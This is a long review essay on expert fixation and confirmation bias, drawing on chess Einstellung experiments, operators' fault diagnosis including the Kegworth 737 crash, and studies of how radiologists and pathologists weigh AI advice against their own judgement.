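The players who failed said they had looked for a shorter mate. In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same three researchers used an eye tracker to check whether they had. They gave one group of Candidate Masters the position with both mates and another group the position with only the short one. Nobody in the first group found the short mate, and everybody in the second group did.

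Each mate depended on a few squares that did not matter for the other, so the researchers could tell from a player's eye movements which mate the player was considering. Players with both mates available kept looking at the squares of the smothered mate the whole time they believed they were searching for alternatives, and spent little time on the squares that mattered for the short mate. Players with only the short mate available divided their attention evenly at first, then concentrated on the right squares shortly before they announced the answer.

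Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, explain this as a loop. A familiar feature brings an idea to mind, and the idea directs attention to whatever is relevant to it. The player picks up more information that fits the idea and less that does not, which makes the idea look even better. The players sincerely said they were searching, but they could not tell that their search was biased. Unlike information reduction, this neglect of conflicting information began within seconds and depended on what had just come to mind.

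The effect also persisted after the familiar solution was removed. Experts who had first struggled with both mates available took 78 seconds to find the short mate after the bishop moved. Experts of similar skill who saw only the second version took 37 seconds. Bilalić and colleagues think the old idea was still distracting the first group.

Looking time is an imperfect measure of fixation on a familiar move, because a player can look at the same square for different reasons. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, found that experts who had chosen the best move made many short visits to the region of the familiar move. Some of these experts were apparently working out how their chosen move would affect the pieces there. Players who were stuck made fewer, longer visits.

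### When the familiar move is a blunder

In the smothered-mate position, the familiar answer still won the game. Sheridan and Reingold tested what happens when the familiar answer does harm. They gave 17 expert and 17 novice club players four positions that each seemed to offer a familiar checkmate in one corner of the board, but a defending piece prevented it. In one position, the familiar move was still good, but a move elsewhere was better. In the other three, the familiar move was a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened the player's position.

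When the familiar move was only second best, eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. Those experts kept looking at the familiar region as persistently as those novices did. When the familiar move was a blunder, no expert chose it and most novices avoided it. Both groups gradually looked away from it.

Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder gives players feedback, because players who work out what happens next see that the move fails and have a reason to search again. The comparison includes only one position in which the familiar move was good, and every player saw it before the other three, so some of the difference may come from the position itself. The result is still consistent with the earlier experiments, in which the players who failed had no sign that their answer was inadequate.

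Players do not always notice that a familiar move is bad, however. In one position from Bilalić and colleagues' second experiment, the familiar move led by force to a lost game. Only 13% of Candidate Masters and 75% of the strongest players found the better move, the lowest figure for each group. A familiar move's failure can help players only if they notice it. An analyst who mislabels murky footage and never learns what it showed gets no such help, however serious the mistake.

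### The case that experts become rigid

In the best-known experiment supporting expert rigidity, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had expert and novice bridge players play against a computer under altered rules. Some changes were superficial and affected how the game looked, while others were deep and affected how play worked. Novices suffered more from the superficial changes, but experts had more trouble than novices with the deep ones, plausibly because the experts had automatic habits that depended on the old rules, whereas the novices had little to unlearn.

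Even so, the experts played the altered game better than the novices. Suppose a deep change cuts an expert's score from 90 to 70 and a novice's from 50 to 45. The expert loses four times as many points but still scores far higher. The scores after the change matter when deciding whom to put on shift, while the expert's 20-point loss matters when planning retraining.

A study on tax advice comes closer to showing that experience in a profession can hurt performance on the profession's own work. *Analogical transfer and expertise in legal reasoning* (Marchant, Robinson and colleagues, 1991) compared students on an introductory tax course with experienced practitioners from multinational accounting firms. Participants read a decided case and then worked on a new problem. In the first experiment, an analogous case helped both groups a little, and about equally. In two further experiments, the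 researchers tried to strengthen this benefit, for example by supplying several cases. The students then carried over more from the cases, but the practitioners carried over less.

Marchant and colleagues traced the drop to the more experienced practitioners. The extra help had reminded these practitioners of a rule they applied almost automatically, which interfered with the lesson from the cases. The less experienced practitioners responded as the researchers had expected. Trinh (2019), in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, describes the experiments as showing that new rules interfered with experts' reasoning, but Marchant and colleagues attribute the interference to a well-practised rule. The result is therefore closer to the smothered mate than to altered bridge. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers had predicted the opposite and explained the result afterwards.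 Carrying over less from a case also does not mean that the practitioners gave worse tax advice than the students.

Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the Trade-off Between Expertise and Flexibility*, drew such findings together in a theory of cognitive entrenchment, meaning that a person's organised knowledge of a domain has become highly stable. Experts' knowledge becomes stable partly because they use it again and again. Dane argued that experts need not become inflexible, because entrenchment also depends on their task environment and where they direct their attention. An expert who works in a changing environment, or who spends time on tasks outside the domain, should stay more flexible than an equally experienced colleague who does neither.

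The theory is hard to test. Trinh wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet tested Dane's two proposed remedies or measured entrenchment in organisations. Stability alone is also a poor sign of a problem, because correct knowledge should be stable. *A Case for Cognitive Entrenchment* (Phan and Ngu, 2021) argues that settled knowledge can be worth keeping because it saves mental effort.

Trinh suggests instead that experts are able to change but reluctant to, because people expect them to be confident and consistent, and admitting a mistake could damage their reputation. In a small sample of healthcare professionals, a concern with proving one's competence partly explained why those with more expertise were less flexible, and this was less true of humbler experts. The sample is too small to settle much, but it raises the possibility, which the chess experiments exclude, that an operator might know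 their old understanding has failed and defend it anyway.

### Whether changed rules make a new task

Bilalić and colleagues object that the bridge experiment did not test experts, because bridge under new rules is a new game in which nobody is yet an expert. They raise the same objection to a 1995 study in which waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container, because carrying drinks is a different skill from drawing water levels. A better-controlled replication in 1997 also contradicted that study, finding that people experienced in handling liquids did better.

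The objection is valid for the bridge experiment, which shows that skill in one game can interfere with learning a similar one but does not show whether experts are rigid at the game they know. The objection does not apply to the tax experiments, because the tax practitioners were applying tax law.

Despite this objection, operators may still be inflexible, because a software update can turn a familiar system into what is effectively a new one. Suppose a video classifier draws a box around each vehicle, and the box's colour shows its confidence in the label. After an update, the colour shows how long the vehicle has been in view. By Bilalić and colleagues' reasoning, an analyst with ten years on the old version is not yet an expert on the new one. But the analyst keeps the same rank and reputation, and still feels reassured by a green box because green used to mean high confidence, an association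 that a newcomer doesn't have to suppress.

The bridge results suggest that test planners should worry more about experienced analysts when an update is deep rather than superficial. Moving the labels to the other side of the screen is superficial and might trouble newcomers more, but changing what a colour means is deep and gives experienced analysts more to unlearn. This is an inference from a card game. Because most updates leave far more of the old system intact than they change, an experienced analyst will usually still perform better overall than a newcomer, but will make a particular kind of error that the newcomer would not.

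### Routine and adaptive experts

Chess masters who become more flexible with skill and tax practitioners whose habits get in their way may have developed different kinds of expertise. *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) distinguishes routine experts from adaptive experts. Routine experts carry out a procedure quickly, accurately and automatically, but they cannot adapt it well to new problems. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedure works, so they can explain it, judge whether a variation would be acceptable and change the procedure when conditions change. Hatano and Inagaki count mental models as part of this understanding, because people can use them to simulate situations they have never met.

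Practice can produce skill without understanding. In one of Hatano's studies, children who took after-school abacus lessons became faster and more accurate at adding and subtracting on paper, but did not gain a better understanding of why one carries or borrows a digit.

Hatano and Inagaki suggest that the kind of expertise people develop depends partly on how much their work varies. Traditional farmers face different weather and plants every year, so they have to adjust their methods and can see what each adjustment does. Hatano and Inagaki contrast these farmers with an amateur gardener who grows African violets in a greenhouse with automatic temperature and humidity control. The gardener can follow the same instructions successfully hundreds of times without learning what the plants need.

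Many operators work in conditions like those in the greenhouse, which is itself an automated system. Good automation compensates for the variation that would otherwise teach people how a process behaves. Operators could learn by deliberately varying the procedure, but Hatano and Inagaki point out that this puts the result at risk, and few supervisors would want experiments on a working refinery. Chess players, by contrast, face new positions in every game and can try an unusual move with little at stake.

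This account would explain why experience makes some people flexible and others rigid, but Hatano and Inagaki called their ideas about the causes speculative and the evidence scanty. The distinction can also become circular, because a researcher who calls operators "routine experts" for failing to adapt cannot then use the label to explain the failure. The researcher would need to classify operators beforehand, for example by asking them why each step of a procedure is necessary, and then see who copes with a change.

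### What carries over from chess to automation

The effect of a first idea on attention is the chess finding most likely to apply to operators, because it does not seem peculiar to chess and operators also scan displays for signs of what is happening. Radiologists are a closer comparison. After finding one abnormality in an image, they tend to miss others, an effect known as satisfaction of search. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the first finding may draw the eye towards similar features, although researchers still dispute the cause. If operators behave in the same way, their saying that they considered other explanations is weak evidence that they did.

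The estimated loss of three standard deviations does not apply to operators, because it depends on the chess positions the researchers chose and disappeared for experts when the better move was easy enough. The chess players also had advantages that operators often lack. Everything they needed was on the board, the position didn't change while they thought, and the researchers had told them to look for the shortest win or the best move. An operator may have to find a better explanation while readings change and without any hint that one exists.

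The link between skill and flexibility may not carry over to operators either. Chess ratings measure how well people play, whereas employers often know only how long an operator has worked. Someone can play at a chess club for twenty years without becoming a Grand Master, and an operator with twenty years' experience may not have reached a comparable level of skill. Bilalić and colleagues see signs that experts keep control even of highly automatic skills. Practised typists can stop within a couple of keystrokes of an error, and expert table tennis players adjust the bat during the last 150 milliseconds of the ball's flight. In both cases, though, the person gets an almost immediate signal that something needs correcting.

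Chess also leaves out the main worry about operators, which is that they misunderstand the system itself. A Candidate Master who misses the short mate still knows how every piece moves, whereas some of the 747 pilots who looked at the wrong mode label and did nothing may not have known what it meant for their descent. Spending longer looking for a better action would not correct that kind of misunderstanding.

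## How operators come to confirm a wrong diagnosis

An operator can hold on to a wrong diagnosis by favouring it when choosing what to check, interpreting the result and deciding when to stop. Suppose the level in a refinery tank is falling and the operator wrongly thinks the inlet pump has failed. The operator might examine only the pump, dismiss a normal flow reading as a sensor fault, or stop checking after finding one low reading.

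Experienced people sometimes hold on to a wrong diagnosis despite evidence against it. It is much harder to show that they treat that evidence unfairly, because haste, forgetting and mistaken beliefs about an instrument can lead to the same error.

### Testing cases that ought to fit

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason asked 29 students to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other sets of three. He told them whether each set fitted the rule, and they announced the rule once they felt sure. A typical student guessed "numbers that go up by two", tried 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, learned that both fitted, and announced the guess. The actual rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Only six students were right the first time they announced a rule.

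Every set that goes up by two also increases, so testing more of these sets could not have exposed the mistake. The student needed to try a set that the guess ruled out, such as 1, 2, 3, and learn that it also fitted the rule.

Psychologists long treated this result as a standard demonstration of confirmation bias. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that the students were using a positive test strategy, which means testing cases they expected to fit. This differs from avoiding bad news, because a case expected to fit may not. Klayman and Ha showed that positive testing is often the quickest way to discover that a guess is wrong, especially when what one is looking for is rare.

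Suppose a video classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 clips, and an analyst suspects that the errors are the 50 clips of buses filmed at night. Only 25 of the errors are among those clips, and the other 25 are among the remaining 950. If the analyst checks a night-time bus clip, there is a 50% chance that the label is correct, which would contradict the suspicion. If the analyst checks one of the other clips, the chance of finding an error, which would also contradict it, is 25 in 950, or under 3%. Checking a suspected clip is therefore about 19 times as likely to show that the analyst is wrong. Faults in working systems are usually rare, so operators will often be more likely to discover a wrong diagnosis by checking the cases they suspect.

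Positive testing fails when the guess is too narrow, as it was for Wason's students. Suppose an analyst thinks a classifier mislabels buses at night, when it actually mislabels every large vehicle at night. Each night-time bus clip will have the wrong label, as the analyst expects. Only night-time clips of other large vehicles could show that the problem is wider.

A check does not support a diagnosis over a rival explanation that predicts the same result. If an operator thinks a pump has failed, a low flow reading at the refinery tank fits that diagnosis, but a blocked inlet pipe would also reduce the flow. The operator needs a check that would give different results under the two explanations, such as whether the pump is turning.

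### Pilots reasoning about a failed vacuum pump

People with relevant knowledge can be good at choosing such checks. In *Modeling Fault Diagnosis as the Activation and Use of a Frame System*, Smith, Giffin and colleagues (1986) read 26 pilots a description of a flight in cloud. The airspeed was rising and the altitude was falling, but the artificial horizon, which shows whether the aircraft's nose is up or down, indicated level flight. The pilots thought aloud and could ask for any other information a cockpit would provide.

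The cause was a failed vacuum pump. The pump drives the artificial horizon, which had started to drift, and the imagined pilot had unknowingly followed it into a descending turn. Smith and colleagues analysed 20 participants after excluding four who lacked the knowledge to solve the problem and two who misread the scenario or did not follow instructions. Eleven identified the vacuum failure, four blamed the artificial horizon itself, one blamed a downdraft, and four decided they could not diagnose the problem.

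The pilots often tested their current hypothesis by asking for a reading that it predicted (positive testing), and they often dropped the hypothesis as soon as they heard the answer. For example, those who suspected ice asked for the outside temperature and learned that it was too warm for ice to form. Smith and colleagues suggested that domain knowledge helps people reject their own hypotheses because they know what they should see if a hypothesis is true.

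This is evidence against a general habit of seeking only confirming information. But the pilots were in a room with nothing at stake, and an experimenter told them each reading. Smith and colleagues warned that they had not studied how pilots diagnose faults in flight, where they have to find the readings themselves while flying the aircraft.

The four pilots who gave up had a different difficulty. When the researchers later asked what the instruments had shown, all 16 pilots who had named a cause remembered the level reading on the artificial horizon, but none of the four did. That reading conflicted with the other two and was the main clue to the fault. The four pilots may have paid little attention to it from the start, or may have forgotten it because they could not make sense of it. Either way, they had lost this evidence without necessarily being attached to any diagnosis.

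### How much a contrary reading should count

Even a well-chosen check helps only if the operator gives the result enough weight. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says how much is enough:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the reading if the diagnosis is right ÷ chance of it if the diagnosis is wrong)

Suppose an operator is 95% sure of a diagnosis, which is odds of 19 to 1, and then sees three independent readings that are each four times as likely if the diagnosis is wrong as if it is right. Each reading should divide the odds by 4. After all three, the odds are 19 to 64, so the operator should be only about 23% sure.

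Now suppose the operator gives each reading a quarter of its proper weight. Weight here means how far a reading moves the logarithm of the odds, because the effects of separate readings add up on that scale. Each reading then divides the odds by the fourth root of 4, about 1.41, instead of by 4, and the operator needs nine readings before the diagnosis looks less likely than not.

| Contrary readings | Confidence with full weight | Confidence with a quarter of the weight |
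|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 83% | 93% |
| 2 | 54% | 90% |
| 3 | 23% | 87% |
| 8 | under 0.1% | 54% |
| 9 | under 0.1% | 46% |

After three readings, the second operator's confidence has fallen by only eight percentage points, and the operator may feel open-minded because it has fallen at all. Few emergencies last long enough for the operator to get six more readings.

Stopping early can do the same harm as weighing readings unfairly. An operator who gives every reading its full weight but stops after two is still 54% sure of the wrong diagnosis and may act on it.

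Slow updating is not always a mistake. The calculation assumes that the readings are independent, but three alarms that depend on the same broken sensor should count for little more than one. It also assumes that the operator knows how reliable the instrument is. A reading that appears 80% of the time when the diagnosis is wrong and 20% of the time when it is right is four times as likely when the diagnosis is wrong. An operator who believes that the gauge gives this reading 57% of the time even when the diagnosis is right would consider it only 1.4 times as likely, and would be right to give it a quarter of the weight.

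Both operators would appear equally slow to change their minds, but the second is reasoning correctly from a false belief about the gauge. A test that measures how far operators update their beliefs must therefore account for how reliable they think each source is, including when the contrary evidence is advice from an AI system.

### The Kegworth crash

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 crashed near Kegworth, England, killing 47 of the 126 people on board. One engine had been damaged, and the pilots had shut down the other. *When mental models go wrong* (Denis Besnard, David Greathead and Gordon Baxter, 2004) uses the crash to show how a coincidence can make a false belief look proven. The official *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990) confirms the coincidence and describes in detail what the pilots did and did not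 notice.

As the aircraft climbed through 28,300 feet, part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The pilots felt heavy vibration and smelled burning, but no warning light or alarm showed which engine was at fault. The commander took over the controls and asked the first officer which engine it was. He answered, "It's the le... it's the right one." About 19 seconds after the vibration began, the commander ordered him to throttle the engine back, and the first officer closed the throttle of the right engine, which had been running normally.

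Within a second or two, the noise and shuddering stopped. They had come from surging in the damaged left engine, where the airflow repeatedly broke down. Trimble concluded that the surging most probably stopped because the crew had just disconnected the autothrottle, which had been varying the engine's power. The pilots naturally thought that closing the right throttle had stopped the noise and shuddering. About two minutes after the trouble began, they shut down the right engine, and the commander recalled that the last of the smoke and smell then cleared.

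Besnard and colleagues call this a co-occurrence, in which two events happen in the order an operator expects and the operator concludes that the first caused the second. The pilots could have drawn this conclusion without being biased. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they were only 60% sure the right engine was at fault. Suppose also that the shuddering stops 90% of the time when a crew throttles back the faulty engine, and 5% of the time, by chance, when it throttles back the healthy one. When the shuddering stops, the odds that the right engine is at fault rise by a factor of 18, and the pilots should become 96% sure. Trimble thought that only "an exceptional crew" would have questioned the connection.

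Other evidence, however, pointed to the left engine. Its vibration gauge had gone to the top of the scale within two seconds of the blade failure and stayed there for about three minutes, and its fuel flow was erratic. Many passengers and three of the cabin crew had seen fire or sparks from the left engine. Some of those passengers were puzzled when the commander announced trouble with the right engine, but none of them told the crew. The flight attendants who had seen the fire said they did not hear him mention the right engine.

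Neither pilot remembered seeing a high vibration reading. The commander said that he rarely looked at the vibration gauges because he thought them unreliable. This was a fair opinion of the gauges on many older jets, which picked up vibration from other sources, such as uneven runways. Operators had removed them from several types of aircraft, including the DC-9, which the commander had flown as a captain before he moved to the 737. The 737-400 had a better system that filtered out vibration unrelated to the engines' rotating parts, but his training had not drawn attention to the improvement. In 1988 Boeing had issued a procedure for high engine vibration that relied on these gauges, and the airline had sent copies to its 737 pilots, but this does not seem to have changed his habit.

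The commander gave a second reason for suspecting the right engine. He thought the smoke was coming from the passenger cabin and that most of the cabin's air came from the right engine. This reasoning would have been fairly sound on other aircraft he had flown, but on the 737-400 the left engine also supplied some of the cabin's air. Trimble doubted that this reasoning had much influence, because the commander had only seconds to think and did not learn until later that there had been smoke in the cabin. More probably, he accepted the first officer's answer.

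The commander had 13,176 hours of flying experience, including 763 on all versions of the 737 but only 23 on the 737-400. The first officer had 3,290 hours, including 192 on all versions of the 737 and 53 on the 737-400. The commander's distrust of the gauges is therefore an example of old knowledge carried over to a new system, rather than evidence that long practice with a system makes people overlook its faults.

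The first officer, by contrast, had never flown a jet before joining the 737 fleet, so he had no experience of bad gauges on older jets. But his training had not taught him to use the vibration gauge to identify a failed engine. The gauge was also easy to overlook, because its pointer was a small light close to a larger number of the same colour.

The crew's first action made the mistake harder to discover. Once the right engine was idling, they could no longer compare the two sets of instruments and see that it had been running normally. About seven minutes after the trouble began, the commander began to review what had happened, asking "Now what indications did we actually get". Messages from air traffic control interrupted him, and he did not return to the question. The left engine produced extra power when he asked for it during the approach, which gave him another reason to trust it.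 It failed 2.4 nautical miles from the runway, too late for the crew to restart the right one.

Two other British 737-400s suffered the same kind of blade failure in June 1989, and both crews identified the right engine to throttle back or shut down. One commander said the vibration gauge was the only instrument that showed him which engine had failed. This suggests that pilots could read the gauge well enough when they looked at it. But both crews had presumably heard about Kegworth, which happened five months earlier. On the first aircraft, the vibration also continued after the crew shut down the damaged engine, so they never had the apparent improvement that misled the pilots at Kegworth.

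### Attention locked to the first fault

Operators may also miss contrary evidence because one problem takes all their attention. In *Fault management in process control*, Neville Moray and Ira Rotenberg (1989) recorded people's eye movements and control actions as they ran a simulated industrial plant. When one part failed, people concentrated on it and tended to deal with faults one at a time, so they were slow to deal with a second fault elsewhere. Researchers call this delay cognitive lock-up.

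Lock-up can keep an operator from correcting a wrong diagnosis if the second fault is a clue to the real cause of the first. Suppose a refinery operator is busy with the inlet pump when a second tank, which the pump does not supply, also begins to empty. This suggests a problem further upstream, but the operator will not draw that conclusion until they look at the second tank.

Jipp (2016), in *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, tested whether some people are more prone to lock-up than others. Eighty-five participants monitored simulated aircraft systems in which one failure followed another. They also took standard tests of sustained attention and of working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information briefly. Participants reacted more slowly to the second failure than to the first. Those with better working memory and attention reacted faster to both, and their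 advantage was larger on the second.

These results suggest that lock-up comes partly from limited mental capacity. An operator who is slow to notice contrary evidence may therefore lack the capacity to process it, rather than be trying to avoid it. But the participants were students aged 18 to 39, according to *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016), a summary from the society that publishes the journal. The first failure was in the autopilot and the second in an engine, so the type of failure, as well as its order, may explain some of the delay. The experiment also cannot show whether years of practice would free enough capacity to prevent lock-up.

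An experiment on computer aids gives another hint about where diagnosis goes wrong. Yoon and Hammer (1985), in *Aiding the operator during novel fault diagnosis*, proposed an aid for faults that an operator's training and procedures do not cover, and intended it to counter some of the biases in people's decisions. Yoon and Hammer (1988), in *Deep-reasoning fault diagnosis*, then compared four kinds of help:

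- predicting how the system would behave if it were working normally
- combining separate observations into a picture of what the system was actually doing
- pointing out differences between the normal and the actual behaviour
- pointing out differences between the actual behaviour and what a hypothesis about the fault would predict

The second and third kinds of help almost doubled people's diagnostic performance. The fourth targets confirmation bias most directly, by showing people where their hypothesis does not fit, but Yoon and Hammer did not report a comparable gain from it. People may have found it harder to keep track of what the system was doing than to accept that their hypothesis was wrong. But this is only one experiment, and some kinds of help may have been easier to use than others.

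Symptoms are particularly hard to keep track of when they disappear during the diagnosis. *A Symptom Bookkeeping Aiding for Fault Diagnosis in Dynamic Systems* (Kim, Yoon and Choi, 1997) describes how one symptom can hide another, and how an operator's own actions can remove a symptom from view. The operator then has to remember the symptom, which is difficult because it often makes sense only in the context in which it appeared. The Kegworth pilots had this problem when they closed the right throttle and lost the readings that would have shown that the right engine was working normally. Neither pilot had taken those readings in beforehand.

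### Judging a diagnosis by how it turned out

Critics of accident analysis object that investigators call a belief biased only because it proved false. If so, "confirmation bias" renames the error without explaining it. At Kegworth, the pilots shut down the right-hand engine when the left one was damaged. If the right-hand engine had been the damaged one, they would have made the same quick decision, felt the same relief and ignored the same gauges, and people might have praised them for acting decisively.

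People who know how something ended misjudge how predictable it was. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely than those who were not told did, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. The chess experts who overestimated how many of their peers would find the short checkmate made the same mistake.

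One answer to the objection is to judge people's actions by a standard that existed before they acted. Boeing's training required pilots to evaluate all the cockpit indications and to take no action until they had positively identified the problem. The Kegworth pilots throttled back an engine within about 20 seconds, and neither could later say which reading had led them to choose that engine. They would have broken the rule even if they had happened to choose the right one.

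This shows that the pilots were hasty, but not that they had confirmation bias. To show bias, an investigator would need to know that they noticed the evidence against their diagnosis and gave it less weight than equally good evidence for it. Neither pilot remembered the high vibration reading, so they may never have weighed it. The commander's habit of skipping the gauges also began long before he made the diagnosis.

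Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions at work, objects more broadly that many laboratory studies have shown confirmation bias but a number of studies in natural settings have not found it (quoted by Collins in *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research*). He adds that researchers who criticise the bias in their participants keep running experiments to confirm their own theories. The pilots who promptly dropped the idea of ice fit Klein's view, although they too were in an artificial setting. But whether or not the bias is rare in natural settings, it is hard to detect there, because researchers often do not know what evidence was available or how much it should have counted.

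Simulators avoid some of these difficulties, since the researchers choose the fault and know what the displays showed. In *Human Error* (1990), James Reason describes David Woods's analysis of 99 simulated emergencies involving 23 experienced nuclear power plant crews. The crews noticed about half of their errors in carrying out actions, but none of their errors in diagnosing the state of the plant. Only people who came in with a fresh view caught those. Woods found that wrong diagnoses tended to survive even as contrary evidence built up, and thought fixation was the most common reason.

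This is stronger evidence than Kegworth that experienced operators can hold on to a wrong diagnosis, because it covers many crews working on the kind of plant they knew. It does not show that novices would have done better, or whether the crews overlooked the contrary readings, explained them away or had good reason to distrust them. Researchers could distinguish these last three possibilities by giving operators equally reliable readings for and against a diagnosis, checking that they noticed each one, and recording how much each changed their confidence.

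## How experts judge AI advice against their own beliefs

Researchers who study AI advice can record an expert's judgement before and after the advice arrives, which accident investigators can rarely do. In their experiments, some professionals keep a wrong view when the AI is right, and some give up a correct view when the AI is wrong. Most of this evidence concerns judgements on single cases, and much less of it concerns whether experts' mental models of the AI change.

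### Two beliefs that affect each other

An expert who receives AI advice has one belief about the case and another about the system. An analyst may believe that a clip shows a truck, and also that the classifier is usually right about trucks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) treats the second belief as a mental model of the AI's "error boundary", the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Such a model covers more than overall accuracy, since two equally accurate classifiers can fail on different clips. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

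Each belief affects the other. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that a clip shows a truck rather than a bus. The analyst thinks it equally likely that the classifier is good, meaning right 95% of the time, or useless, meaning right half the time. Bayes' rule gives these results:

| | Before the label | Label is "truck" | Label is "bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the clip shows a truck | 90% | 96% | 77% |
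| Confidence that the classifier is good | 50% | 63% | 22% |

Both figures rise after a matching label and fall after a conflicting one. A matching label also makes the next one more convincing, because the analyst now has a higher opinion of the classifier. After five matching labels on clips like this one, the analyst should be 94% sure that the classifier is good, without having learned what any of the clips really showed.

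The analyst's reasoning so far is correct, since someone who is right 90% of the time has good grounds to suspect a source that disagrees. But analysts who are less accurate than they think can misjudge the classifier, because they are judging it by their own answers. Confirmation bias makes this worse. A biased analyst might stay 90% sure of the truck and blame the whole disagreement on a bad classifier.

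In guidance for the health service, Health Education England warns that clinicians may uncritically accept AI output that agrees with their intuition, or show "rejection bias" by dismissing conflicting output without due consideration. But the table shows that even a fair-minded expert should trust agreeing advice more than conflicting advice, so experiments that find only this difference do not demonstrate bias.

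### Errors that the expert and the system share

An expert who checks advice against their own opinion can catch the system's errors only where the two differ. Suppose an analyst and a classifier label 100 clips as showing either a truck or a bus, and each gets 10 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 18 clips and agree on about 82, of which about 81 will have the right label, so agreement is strong evidence that the label is right. If they mislabel the same 10 clips, they will agree on all 100, and the classifier will seem perfect to the analyst.

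Shared errors are likely when the analyst and the classifier work from the same blurred footage, or when developers trained the classifier on labels from similar analysts. If the developers later correct all 10 errors, the classifier will start to disagree with the analyst on those clips, and the analyst may conclude that it has become worse even though it no longer makes errors.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Rosenbacke in which medical professionals assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with AI help. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the physicians revised it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors. The physicians had no particular reason to reconsider, since the only new evidence they had supported their diagnosis. That share would be different with an AI that made different mistakes.

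### Radiologists who saw the same X-ray as the AI

Experts should therefore discount agreement from a source that relies on the same evidence as they do. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists do not seem to do this. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of each abnormality in chest X-rays of past patients, with and without AI predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

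The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also made radiologists who had been unsure more accurate, but made those who had been confident that the patient was clear less accurate.

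To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

log odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI's prediction) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who reasoned perfectly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI (b) and their own reading (d), after allowing for any overlap between the two. The radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own reading. Overlap does not explain this, because the weights were still 0.53 for the AI and 1.02 for their own reading in a version of the model that assumed radiologists did allow for it.

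However, that second version fitted the data less well. The radiologists behaved as if the AI's prediction were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. This mistake can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain abnormality, and a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow that should lead the AI to give a probability of about 60%. If the AI instead gives 30%, the radiologist should become less worried. But a radiologist who treats the AI as an independent source will compare the 30% only with the usual 10%, and become more worried. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, where correct reasoning would have lowered them.

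The model assumes the AI's advice gets the same weight whether or not it agrees with the radiologists, so these results do not show that they favour advice that matches their own view. In a survey at the end, only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI inaccurate and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Before they started, they had seen 50 example cases with the AI's output, and about 60% had used some AI tool in radiology, but none had long experience with this one. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a wrong mental model of the AI's predictions.

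### Pathologists who changed their estimates

An experiment on 28 pathology experts, 15 of whom had more than 15 years' experience, tested whether experts give more weight to advice that agrees with them. They looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with an AI's prediction on the screen. A ten-second countdown put them under time pressure for half the images in each round. The predictions came from a real AI that was very accurate on about half the images and often wrong on the rest.

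In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report how often AI advice misled experts who were estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. A common laboratory test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, an expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. These switches corrected a wrong answer 29 times and made a right answer wrong 38 times. Even so, the AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results can hold because an estimate can move much closer to the true value without crossing 25%, while a small change near 25% can make a right answer wrong.

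The 38 harmful changes are about 7% of all the estimates, similar to the 6–11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because experts could make this error only when they had been right and the AI was wrong. However, visual estimates vary from one day to the next, so some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI. No group estimated the images twice without it, so the number is unknown.

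*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* uses the same experiment to look for confirmation bias. The researchers took cases where the expert's first and final estimates were both off by more than five points, and compared advice within 15 points of the first estimate with advice further away. They then estimated how strongly the final estimate depended on the AI's prediction and on the expert's first estimate.

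| | AI close to the expert's first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI's prediction | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight on the expert's own estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Share of the distance moved towards the AI | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |
| Number of estimates | 78 | 139 |

The experts apparently gave the AI's advice more weight when it shared their mistake, and they were more confident in the result. If they had given all advice the same weight, the first two rows would show no such difference between the columns.

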